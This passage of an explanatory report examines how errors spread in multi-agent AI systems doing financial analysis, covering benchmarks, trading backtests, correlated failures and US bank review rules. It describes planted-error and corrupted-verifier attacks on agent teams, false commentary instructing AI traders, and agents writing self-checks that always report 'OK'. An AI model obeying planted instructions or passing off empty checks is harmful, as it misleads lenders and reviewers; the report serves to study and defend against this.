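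A third set of experiments, in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), tested both ordinary and planted errors. Six agents discussed 1,317 general-knowledge questions over five rounds. Without an attack, the amplification factor was 1.00, meaning the team neither reduced nor amplified its errors. The factor was 1.28 when one agent introduced false claims and 1.45 when the agent that verified claims was corrupted. In the last case, the share of false claims rose from 8.9 per cent in the first round to 16.4 per cent in the fifth.

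### How the structure of a team affects its errors

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of team structures. They tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations. Every configuration of a task used the same prompts and tools. The computing budget was also equal, so a single agent got more rounds of work than each member of a team.

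The table gives the average score of a single agent and the relative change when an independent team (no contact between agents) or a centralised team (run by an orchestrator) did the same work.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across websites | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% |
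| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 0.522 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Sequential planning | 0.568 | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent, so using more agents had no general benefit. On Finance Agent, one worker could search company filings while others studied regulation and operations. On PlanCraft, teams invented separate jobs for a task that took one agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item.

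The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in each trace. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because a team that uses many tokens redoing work or resolving confusion can have a high factor and still reach the right answer.

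For wrong answers, Kim and colleagues define a separate factor, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratios in the last column below, calculated from the study's average success rates, are slightly lower.

| Structure | Amplification in the trace | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
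| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

The difference between the two measures is especially clear in finance. Independent teams have the highest trace factor, 17.2, but on Finance Agent they failed about 45 per cent of tasks, compared with 65 per cent for a single agent and 37 per cent for centralised teams. Their high trace factor is therefore not a good reason for a lender to reject them.

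Team structure also affected which errors remained. Single agents left out needed context at a rate of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for centralised teams. Numerical drift, meaning a figure more than 5 per cent off after rounding or unit mistakes, fell much less, from 20.9 to 24.1 per cent for single agents to 18.3 per cent for centralised teams, and it rose to 26.4 per cent in hybrid teams. An orchestrator seems to help more with missing context than with wrong numbers, so a reviewer still has to check the numbers in its report.

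Kim and colleagues attribute the lower error amplification in centralised teams to the orchestrator, which can catch errors before it combines the results. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this checking, because centralised teams also divide the work differently and go through several rounds. A direct test would compare two orchestrators that differ only in whether they check what they receive.

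The researchers also built a regression to predict each configuration's score from the model's capability, the task and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in scores on configurations held back for testing (R² = 0.373). A simpler version with only capability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36 per cent, so the coordination measures added little. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658), but high amplification was associated with lower scores on tasks where single agents performed well.

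The regression is also the source of the 45 per cent threshold above which extra agents tend to hurt. The estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236P

Here P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a score of about 45 per cent. The 0.236 estimate was statistically significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers allowed for the results coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The 45 per cent threshold did hold for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests. It is a useful rough guide, but too imprecise for a lender to treat a score of 44 per cent differently from one of 46.

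The regression was better at ranking structures than at predicting scores, and it picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the held-back configurations. It did less well on newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best at web research, but centralised or decentralised teams did better with all three.

Other work supports the view that the benefit of using several agents depends on the task. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team equal thinking budgets for questions that required linking several facts. The single agents generally matched or beat the teams. Adding agents can also change how a system fails without changing how often it fails. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*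 (2026), one-agent and two-agent systems had similar pass rates, but the two-agent systems more often exceeded their time or tool-call limits.

### How much agreement between agents is worth

Agreement is strong evidence only if the agents reached their answers separately. Suppose three agents each calculate the debt ratio from the filings, each is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the team takes the majority answer. The chance that at least two are wrong is:

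3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

If three agents work independently and each is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong at most about 0.12 per cent of the time. If the second and third agents copy the first, the team is wrong 2 per cent of the time, or about 17 times as often. The reviewer can see three matching answers in either case.

Real teams usually fall somewhere between these two cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes two routes to false consensus. Agents may move towards whatever answer the group seems to favour, or they may share a base model and make the same mistake without communicating. Even different models make correlated errors, so 0.12 per cent is too optimistic for most teams.

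*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a way to use a small pilot to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams this number reaches a ceiling, after which more agents add votes but no new information.

Knowing how many agents looked at the source is more useful to a reviewer than knowing how many agree. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that agreement should be judged by whether it rests on independent evidence. They note that an early error can enter a system's memory as an assumption and later look like confirmation.

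The credit memo's trace can show which agents opened the accounts. If only the filings agent did, the $200 million in the model, the text and the orchestrator's summary is one piece of evidence repeated three times. To get a second piece, a reviewer could have another agent extract the figure from the accounts without seeing the first answer.

An agent's high confidence doesn't guarantee that its answer is correct either. In Jamshidi's experiments, answers given with very high confidence were more accurate than the rest, but 6.4 per cent of the claims in them were false.

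### Checking before results are merged

An error is easiest to find before other agents have used it. When the filings agent hands over its figures, a reviewer can check the EBITDA figure and the period it covers against the accounts. Once the orchestrator has assembled the memo, the same error may have affected the debt ratio, the repayment forecast, the proposed interest rate and the recommendation. The reviewer then has to notice that one of these looks wrong, trace the problem back to the EBITDA figure, and find everything else that depends on that figure.

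The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose is an automatic check of this kind. Their software sits between the agents and splits every message into separate claims. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed, and then does one of three things:

- If the record supports the claim, the software passes it on.
- If the record contradicts the claim, the software returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the claim.
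- If the record doesn't settle the matter, the software either looks for outside evidence or passes the claim on with a warning, depending on the setting.

The researchers planted errors in three frameworks and tested three settings against them. They also tested a simpler defence in which each agent reviewed its own message before sending it.

| Defence | Outputs free of the planted error | Tokens per usable, error-free output |
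|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Pass on all uncertain claims with a warning | 89% | 21,227 |
| Verify uncertain claims from central agents only | 93% | 30,844 |
| Verify all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,610 |

Verifying only the claims from central agents, such as those that combine or summarise results, worked almost as well as verifying every claim and used a little over half as many tokens. This fits the earlier finding that an orchestrator's errors spread furthest. A lender with little time for review should therefore start with the orchestrator's outputs and the figures that feed the most later calculations.

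Detecting an error was not enough to stop it from spreading. When the researchers let the software detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1 per cent of outputs were free of the error, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. A reviewer who checks a figure early likewise needs the power to stop it from being passed on. If the modelling agent keeps working while a query about EBITDA is pending, the error will already be in the forecast when the answer arrives.

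The software also needs a reliable source to check against. The researchers had built a knowledge base for it in these tests, yet the two stricter settings kept only 77 per cent of outputs clean in one framework when the planted error was presented as an urgent security warning. The period missing from the credit memo would be even harder to catch, because the software could confirm the $200 million and pass it on unless the record also required a period.

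The whole team relies on whoever performs the early check. In Jamshidi's experiments, external verification was the most effective single defence, cutting the share of false claims from 11.8 to 8.9 per cent, but a corrupted verifier also caused the most damage. If the lender uses a checking agent before the merge, it should give that agent the filings and not just the filings agent's summary. A reviewer could also check some of the figures the agent approves, because the rest of the team will treat them as settled.

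## What errors do AI agents make in financial analysis?

When the strongest AI agents get a financial model wrong, they have usually misread the instructions or made a choice an experienced analyst wouldn't have made. Faulty formulas are a much less common cause. The best evidence is MBABench-2.0, a test that Poeltl, Yen and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*.

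### Building a financial model from scratch

MBABench-2.0 gives an agent only instructions, assumptions, data and a list of questions, and the agent has to build the financial model itself. Most earlier spreadsheet tests ask an agent to fill gaps or repair formulas in a finished workbook. The 101 tasks in MBABench-2.0 range from personal-finance calculators to debt schedules and company valuations. Half are medium-hard or hard, and the longest would take a modeller with at least three years' experience an estimated 33 hours.

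The researchers tested 20 agents built on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Several models appeared in more than one product, such as a coding tool and an Excel add-in.

Software checked accuracy by comparing the agent's answers with the correct ones, and one wrong answer made the whole attempt inaccurate. There were also 128 quality criteria, such as whether the workbook states its units and keeps its assumptions in one place. Fixed rules checked 19 of these, and an AI judge checked the other 109. When experts graded 12 of the workbooks, the judge agreed with them on 96.4 per cent of decisions but missed 11.1 per cent of the violations they found. To pass, an attempt had to be accurate and have no more than eight quality violations, with stricter limits for the more important criteria.

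The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed 16 per cent of the tasks. Scores were considerably higher when only accuracy counted. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks, and the most accurate agent got every answer right on 59 per cent of tasks rated medium or harder and on 45 per cent of the hard tasks.

The share of the agent's figures that were wrong could be far below 41 per cent. One task has 130 questions, and an agent with an independent 99.5 per cent chance of answering each correctly would get them all right only 52 per cent of the time. The study has no human baseline, so we can't tell how often an experienced modeller would meet the same standard. However, one wrong figure in a model may be enough to change a lender's decision.

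### Misreading and poor judgement

Poeltl and colleagues examined every inaccurate attempt and identified five causes.

| Cause | Share of inaccurate attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while a committed credit line sits unused |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
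| Errors in building the model | 11% | Booking a payroll-tax payment as an inflow, or modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100 per cent |

The causes of inaccurate attempts differed between stronger and weaker agents. Among the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, which the study calls frontier agents, misreading and poor judgement caused 85 per cent of inaccurate attempts, and errors in building or delivering the financial model caused 13 per cent. For the eight agents built on other models, the figures were 52 and 47 per cent. The frontier agents made far fewer building and delivery errors, but they were no better at avoiding misreadings and errors of judgement.

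Checking only the formulas in a frontier agent's workbook can therefore reveal the cause of at most about one in eight of its inaccurate models. In the double salary example, the formula correctly adds up the wrong payments, so the reviewer has to compare the payment schedule with the original instructions to find the error. The unused credit line is harder to catch because the reviewer also has to know what a company would normally do.

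Many of these errors produce believable numbers. In one task, Excel's standard function for valuing future cash flows gives a company's value on 31 December 2026, but the answer should be its value 201 days later. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, failing to adjust for those days would make the result about 4 per cent too low, and a reader of the final report would have no reason to suspect it.

An agent's own checks offer little protection. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast fell between the lowest and highest values from those years, which an average always does. In another, Grok 4.6 wrote a summary cell that showed "OK" unless another cell contained the word "FAIL", so it also showed "OK" when a check had crashed. The researchers found summary flags with this kind of fault in dozens of workbooks.

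Even a correct financial model can fail when someone reuses it with different inputs. Only one agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, answered all 130 questions in the task mentioned earlier. Its workbook still failed because the agent had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and because the workbook broke when important inputs changed substantially. A lender that reused such a model for next year's review would need to check it again.

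### Scores on financial research questions

Tests of financial research show a similar weakness in choosing what to calculate. The best-known test is Finance Agent, from the testing company Vals AI. Its second version, *Finance Agent v2* (2026), has 927 questions about public companies. Each question has several weighted checks, and an answer that gets an essential fact wrong receives no credit. Vals AI has since replaced v2 with version 2.1.

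On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the table with 65.40 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 61.44 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.88 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 53.54 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.51 per cent, well below the result Anthropic reported in May, but version 2 has harder questions and stricter grading.

These averages combine scores that differ widely by type of work. The best score was 84.8 per cent on earnings analysis but only 34.5 per cent on financial modelling. Rankings also differ between tests. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on MBABench-2.0 but ranked 34th on Finance Agent v2.

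The second test, *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, June 2026), grades the steps leading to an answer as well as the answer itself. Fifty-two finance specialists wrote its 928 questions and listed the steps that a correct derivation of each answer needs. The best score was 58.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished within 0.3 percentage points of each other. No model got more than 45 per cent of the final answers right. The specialists kept only questions that at least two AI systems had answered wrongly, so agents should do better on ordinary work.

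An agent can subtract correctly and still get the wrong answer because it started from the wrong figure. In one question, the management of Dayforce, a software company, reported adjusted EBIT (earnings before interest and tax) of $410.5 million, and the user wants to know whether that figure is too high if the cost of developing software counts as a real expense. The correct answer subtracts $90.1 million of development spending from the adjusted figure to get $320.4 million. An agent would be wrong to subtract it from $104.1 million, which is Dayforce's EBIT under official accounting rules.

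Wang and colleagues found that models differed most in how often they used the right sources, periods and definitions. Among attempts that got all of these right, most models had similar calculation scores. The researchers describe this as a pattern, not proof of cause, but it agrees with the MBABench-2.0 results for frontier agents.

A model that gets more final answers right doesn't always produce better derivations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final-answer accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, but Flash scored 2.3 points higher on the derivation. A firm that chooses a model by its final answers may therefore give its reviewers work that is harder to check.

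### Why published trading results overstate reliability

Some multi-agent systems choose investments instead of writing reports. Researchers usually judge them with a backtest, a simulation of how the system would have traded in the past. In March, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, reviewed 12 such systems and two single agents. They set five conditions for a credible test:

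- The model must not have learned the outcomes in training.
- The list of shares must be the one that existed at the time.
- The results must cover several separate periods.
- The returns must be net of trading costs.
- The test must include different market conditions.

None of the systems with published results met more than two.

The first condition matters because a model trained on text from 2024 may already have learned which shares rose in 2023. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, a model listed COVID-19 as a risk when given company earnings calls from 2019, and telling it to ignore later events didn't help. In another study in their survey, trading agents' Sharpe ratios (average return divided by the variability of returns) fell by 51 to 62 per cent once the test period moved past the end of the models' training data. But one team found only a modest bias when predicting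 next-day returns from news.

Trading costs can matter just as much. If buying and selling a share costs 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in total, a system that buys and sells its whole portfolio every trading day, about 250 times a year, loses about 25 to 50 percentage points of annual return. Three of the best-known results, cumulative returns of 405, 114 and 52.8 per cent, leave these costs out.

Changing the test conditions can turn an agent's profit into a loss. FinMem, one of the single agents in the review, originally had a reported gain of 23 per cent on Microsoft shares. It lost 22 per cent when other researchers used a slightly different period and included trading costs. Because they changed both at once, we can't tell how much of the difference came from costs.

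Reporting is better across a larger group of systems, but still incomplete. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, surveyed research up to the end of September and found 80 trading systems with a full test. Of these, 47 reported explicit trading costs, 50 kept their data in time order and 48 accounted for companies that had since disappeared from the market. A paper can report a cost but set it too low, so these counts don't show how many tests were realistic.

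It is also unclear whether coordination between agents improves trading. Kim and colleagues compared team structures on analysts' questions, not on trades. Nguyen and Pham suggest that the way agents coordinate matters more than which model they use, but they say nobody has tested this by changing only the coordination method and keeping the model, memory and tools the same. In two systems, according to their own designers, removing coordination lowered the Sharpe ratio by 15 to 30 per cent, while using a smaller model changed it by 5 to 8 per cent.

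Even useful coordination has to pay for itself. If discussion between agents improves the prices at which a system buys and sells by Δp, and each trade pays a spread s twice, Nguyen and Pham say that coordination is worthwhile only when:

s < Δp / 2

For example, an improvement of 0.04 per cent justifies the discussion only for shares with a spread below 0.02 per cent.

A more common experiment is an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. In *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues (2026) built a team of seven GPT-4o agents to trade shares in large Japanese companies. The backtest ran from September 2023 to November 2025, after the model's training data ended. Each month, the team bought the highest-scoring shares and shorted an equal number of the lowest-scoring ones.

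They tried two versions of the team. In one, the technical and quantitative agents received ready-made indicators and specific tasks, and in the other they received raw data and general instructions. The table shows the Sharpe ratio for portfolios of 50 shares, calculated from the changes the study reports.

| Agent removed | Specific tasks | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.63 |
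| Technical (share-price patterns) | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| Quantitative (financial ratios) | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Qualitative (company reports) | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| News | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| Macro (the wider economy) | 1.06 | 1.04 |

An agent's value depended on the instructions given to the rest of the team. When the agents had specific tasks, removing any of them except the technical agent improved the result. When they had general instructions, the news agent was the only one whose removal made the result worse. Portfolio size also mattered. Under general instructions, the technical agent helped the smallest portfolios and harmed the largest.

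The researchers ran each version 50 times, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers. However, every run used the same 27 months of one country's market, so a different period might favour different agents. The experiment tested only which agents belonged in the team, not how they should coordinate.

### When many firms make the same mistake

A reviewer can judge whether one report is right, but can't tell from it whether hundreds of other firms are making the same mistake. Firms that rely on the same faulty reasoning make the same errors, as agents do when they copy one another. If 20 such lenders each have a 5 per cent chance of overrating a certain type of borrower, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 are wrong together, even though the risk in any single report is no higher than if the lenders had worked independently.

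In MBABench-2.0, seven agents made the same mistake on one question in the 130-question task. The question asked for the cash-flow movement in share capital, which was 26.4 million, but they gave the balance, 933.6 million.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) examines how shared behaviour could affect a market. It divides each trader's action into two parts. One part responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The other part includes reactions to news stories, recent trends and limits on what the trader can hold. These reactions mostly cancel out across many traders if they are independent, but not if they are correlated.

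Let σ² be the variance of r for one trader, ρ the average correlation between traders, and N the number of traders. The variance of the average reaction is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of traders, N, grows, but the second stays the same. In the study's measurements, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. With eight models, the variance would be about 0.011, compared with about 0.003 if the models were independent.

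The researchers measured this correlation by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated reactions, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. Using models from several companies may therefore offer less protection than it seems to. The evidence is thin, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

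Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one stock, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI traders. When the information was accurate, the AI traders' similar behaviour helped keep the price closer to the true value as their number grew.

The result reversed when every AI trader received the same false commentary saying the value signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The average pricing error in a market of only AI traders was then five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction just 42 per cent of the time, whereas all three models tested did so every time with neutral commentary.

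The simulation shows that copies of one model can fail together when they receive the same false information, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. The commentary also included an instruction for the traders to use the lower value, so the test resembles a deliberate attack more than an ordinary mistake. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether different models would fail together. Three models are also too few to establish that more capable ones make markets riskier.

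The simulated market was simple, with only one stock. The researchers ran the false-commentary test only three times for each setting, and the models were small or are now old. The traders began with identical portfolios and reached their limits at similar times, which added to the correlation. Real firms start from different positions, but they can also react to one another's trades in ways that the simulation left out.

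Even so, the general argument applies to lending. If many lenders' agents misread the same accounting term, each lender's reviewer sees only one plausible memo. Only someone who can compare results across firms, such as a financial supervisor, can find the pattern.

### Where each type of error shows

The table below assumes the reviewer receives a written report. "Sources" means the original instructions, the filings and other documents. The working spreadsheet counts as part of the trace because someone who reads only the report doesn't see the spreadsheet's formulas.

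| Type of error | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished output | Answers are blank or show a formula error | Final text |
| Implausible result | More than 100 per cent of customers use a product | Final text, if the report prints the figure |
| Misread instructions | The report gives the balance of share capital instead of its movement | Only in the sources |
| Wrong definition | The analysis starts from the wrong version of EBIT | Only in the sources |
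| Wrong period | The debt ratio uses earnings for the year to June with debt from December | Only in the sources |
| Poor professional judgement | Gross profit includes other income, but the budget figure beside it doesn't | Only in the sources |
| Wrong sign | A payroll-tax payment increases cash | Only in the trace |
| Missing item | The loan schedule has 45 payments instead of 46 | Only in the trace |
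| Empty check | A cell shows "OK" although a check has crashed | Only in the trace |
| Information from the future | The backtest covers months that the model learned about in training | Only in the trace, from the model version and test dates |
| Missing trading costs | A high return ignores the cost of daily trading | Only in the trace, unless the report says so |
| Shared error across firms | Many lenders overrate the same type of borrower | In none of these; only a comparison between firms reveals it |

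## What human review does AI-written financial analysis need, and who must sign it?

Most errors in AI-written financial analysis don't show in the final text, so a reviewer also needs the sources and the working spreadsheet. The reviewer can then match the figures to their sources, repeat the calculations, check that the figures are comparable, question the assumptions and omissions, and decide whether to release the work. Legal requirements depend on the product. In the United States, a named analyst must certify published research on a company's shares or bonds, but the guidance banks use to control their financial models doesn't cover agents that draft credit memos.

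### The review in five steps

The hypothetical credit memo reports debt of 6.0 times EBITDA, within the loan's limit of 7.0. The true ratio is 7.5, but the memo divides debt at the end of December by EBITDA for the year to June.

The review starts with a tie-out, which catches invented figures, copying mistakes and figures from an old version of a filing. Because the $200 million does appear in the filing, the tie-out also has to record what each number measures:

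| Figure | Amount | Period or date | Legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | $200 million | 12 months to 30 June | Whole group |
| Debt | $1,200 million | 31 December | Whole group |

The reviewer then recalculates the results from these figures, without relying on the totals in the agents' spreadsheet. Recalculation catches a payment with the wrong sign or a loan schedule that is one payment short. It doesn't catch the choice of the wrong ratio, because the division is still correct.

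Reconciliation checks that figures from different agents cover the same period and legal entity and use the same currency, units and definitions. This is the step that finds the wrong ratio, because the table shows earnings that end six months before the date of the debt. To correct the ratio, the reviewer removes the oldest six months of earnings and adds the newest. Suppose EBITDA was $110 million from July to December of the previous year and $70 million in the same months of the latest year:

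200 − 110 + 70 = 160

1,200 / 160 = 7.5

The next step is to challenge the memo's assumptions and look for omissions, which could also have exposed the error. With debt of $1,200 million, the borrower stays within the limit only if EBITDA is at least $171 million, so a fall of about 14 per cent from $200 million would cause a breach. An analyst who noticed this small margin would ask for the latest results and find that EBITDA had already fallen by 20 per cent. The analyst might also ask whether the ratio includes the proposed loan. Unless the $20 million replaces existing debt, it raises the correct ratio to 7.6.

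The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators, calls this kind of questioning "effective challenge". It requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made. An analyst who finds the breach but cannot delay the loan lacks that influence.

Finally, the reviewer decides whether to release, return or reject the memo. The reviewer has to return this one, and correcting the ratio alone isn't enough because other parts of the memo also depend on EBITDA. The reviewer should repeat the earlier steps on the corrected memo and sign that specific version, so that no agent can change a figure after approval.

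Software can do much of the early work, but it needs more help from an analyst as the review goes on.

| Step | What software can do | What needs an analyst's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-out | Find each number in the cited document | Choose the right number when a filing gives several versions |
| Recalculation | Repeat the arithmetic and try different inputs | Decide whether the calculation answers the question |
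| Reconciliation | Flag different dates, currencies, units or entities, if the agents recorded them | Decide how to make the figures comparable |
| Challenge | Find missing sections and compare forecasts with past results | Judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and what else the memo should cover |
| Release | Block the memo until every check is complete | Decide whether the work is good enough to use |

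Checking figures against their sources (tie-out) still needs some judgment. For example, a company may publish its own adjusted EBITDA, and a loan agreement may define EBITDA differently again. Software can confirm that a number appears in the accounts, but someone has to read the agreement to know which version the loan's limit applies to.

Misread instructions and poor judgment caused most of the inaccurate models in Poeltl and colleagues' tests, so an analyst should spend most of the available time checking for these errors.

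### Matching the review to the use

A firm can review an internal summary less closely than a $20 million loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, bases its approach on the consequences of failure. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) says a simple rule-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

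*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the right level of human involvement depends on how independently an agent acts, how many actions it takes and whether the bank can reverse them. Campbell's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, likewise favours lighter regulation of low-risk uses.

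Applied to common financial work, these principles suggest the following:

| Use | Main form of oversight | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Internal notes | Review of a sample | Checks some notes in full, and any figure that someone wants to reuse |
| Client research | Approval before use | Checks the evidence and confirms every opinion |
| Credit decisions | Approval before use | Completes all five steps, then decides on the loan |
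| Valuations | Approval before use | Approves the method and main assumptions, and examines unusual results |
| Very fast trades | Limits in advance, with monitoring | Sets the limits, watches the results and can stop the system |

An internal note becomes riskier when someone copies a figure from it into a client report or a credit memo. This could happen often, because US brokers use generative AI most commonly to summarise documents and extract information from them, according to FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the brokerage regulator's 2026 oversight report. A firm can limit its review to a sample of internal notes if it also requires a tie-out, in which figures are checked against their sources, before anyone reuses them.

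For credit decisions, the reviewer should be able to examine each kind of evidence separately. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype for consumer loans that separates the applicant's predicted chance of default, the factors behind that prediction, the relevant lending policy and the supporting data. The prototype leaves the decision to a person.

The prediction in that system comes from a conventional statistical model trained on more than a million loans. Its original probabilities differed from actual default rates by an average of 28.6 percentage points, which an adjustment reduced to 5.9. Recalculating one applicant's score wouldn't reveal this kind of error, so a reviewer also needs to know how the model's past predictions compared with what happened. Tiwari tested the combined output on only one applicant and checked whether its parts were present and valid, so the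 study doesn't show that reviewers make better decisions with it.

Reviewers should check a valuation's assumptions with particular care. One simple method values a company by dividing next year's cash flow by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. If cash flow is $10 million and growth is 2 per cent, a discount rate of 8 per cent gives a value of $167 million, and a rate of 7 per cent gives $200 million. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but lowering the discount rate by one percentage point raises the value by 20 per cent. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result should approve that assumption. The firm can also compare its past valuations with the prices at which it later sold the assets, a form of what the Federal Reserve calls outcomes analysis.

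A person cannot approve each trade in advance when an agent trades faster than a person can read. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists trade execution among the uses that US brokers are beginning to explore. Monitoring also has limits, because a supervisor who sees each trade only after it is complete can at best prevent later ones.

People therefore have to decide in advance how much the system can lose. If an agent can buy $2 million of shares a minute, and a supervisor needs five minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the firm could end up with $10 million of unwanted shares. If that is too much, the firm needs a lower limit on purchases or software that stops them automatically. Xia and colleagues include stop-loss limits and limits on cumulative losses among the risk controls for trading agents. Software outside the agent should enforce such limits,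 so they still apply if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

This problem is older than AI agents. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Market Access Rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the rule, but nobody has to sign for each trade.

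### What US bank regulators require

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance, known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and a footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

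The guidance therefore doesn't cover the debt ratio in the credit memo, whether an agent or a person calculates it. But it does cover a conventional model that predicts defaults, like the one in Tiwari's prototype, even if an agent supplies the inputs. A bank could validate such a model carefully and still get a wrong prediction because an agent supplied earnings for the wrong year, so the reviewer also has to check the inputs the agent passes to the model.

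Banks still have to manage the risks of systems outside the guidance, and the same footnote tells them to choose suitable controls using their own risk management and governance practices. Even for conventional models, the guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

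The new guidance is looser than the old in other ways too. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, explains that the old guidance was meant mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, while the new guidance is most relevant to those with more than $30 billion. The new guidance also puts less emphasis on separating the people who validate a model from those who build it. The quality of validation now depends more on how rigorous the review is than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

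More specific guidance on AI may follow. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, announced that a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, would come "in the near future". Regulators use such requests to collect comments before deciding what to do. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an article by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned on 9 July. Whether the agencies have issued it since is unconfirmed.

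Meanwhile, the OCC has given its examiners their own guidance in a framework published on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new term for AI. The framework suggests that a bank might document what an agent is for, what data it can use, what actions it can take and when a person must review its work. For the credit memo, the lender could specify that the agents may read loan records but not change them, and that an analyst must personally reconcile any ratio close to the loan's limit.

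The framework also suggests naming the executives accountable for AI systems, and monitoring rare but serious failures as well as average performance. But Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards. An examiner can use it to ask better questions, but a bank doesn't break a rule simply by choosing a different form of review.

The umbrella group for state bank regulators has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, so this may affect more institutions than the OCC's framework, although many of them are small. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving AI agents outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial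 system*).

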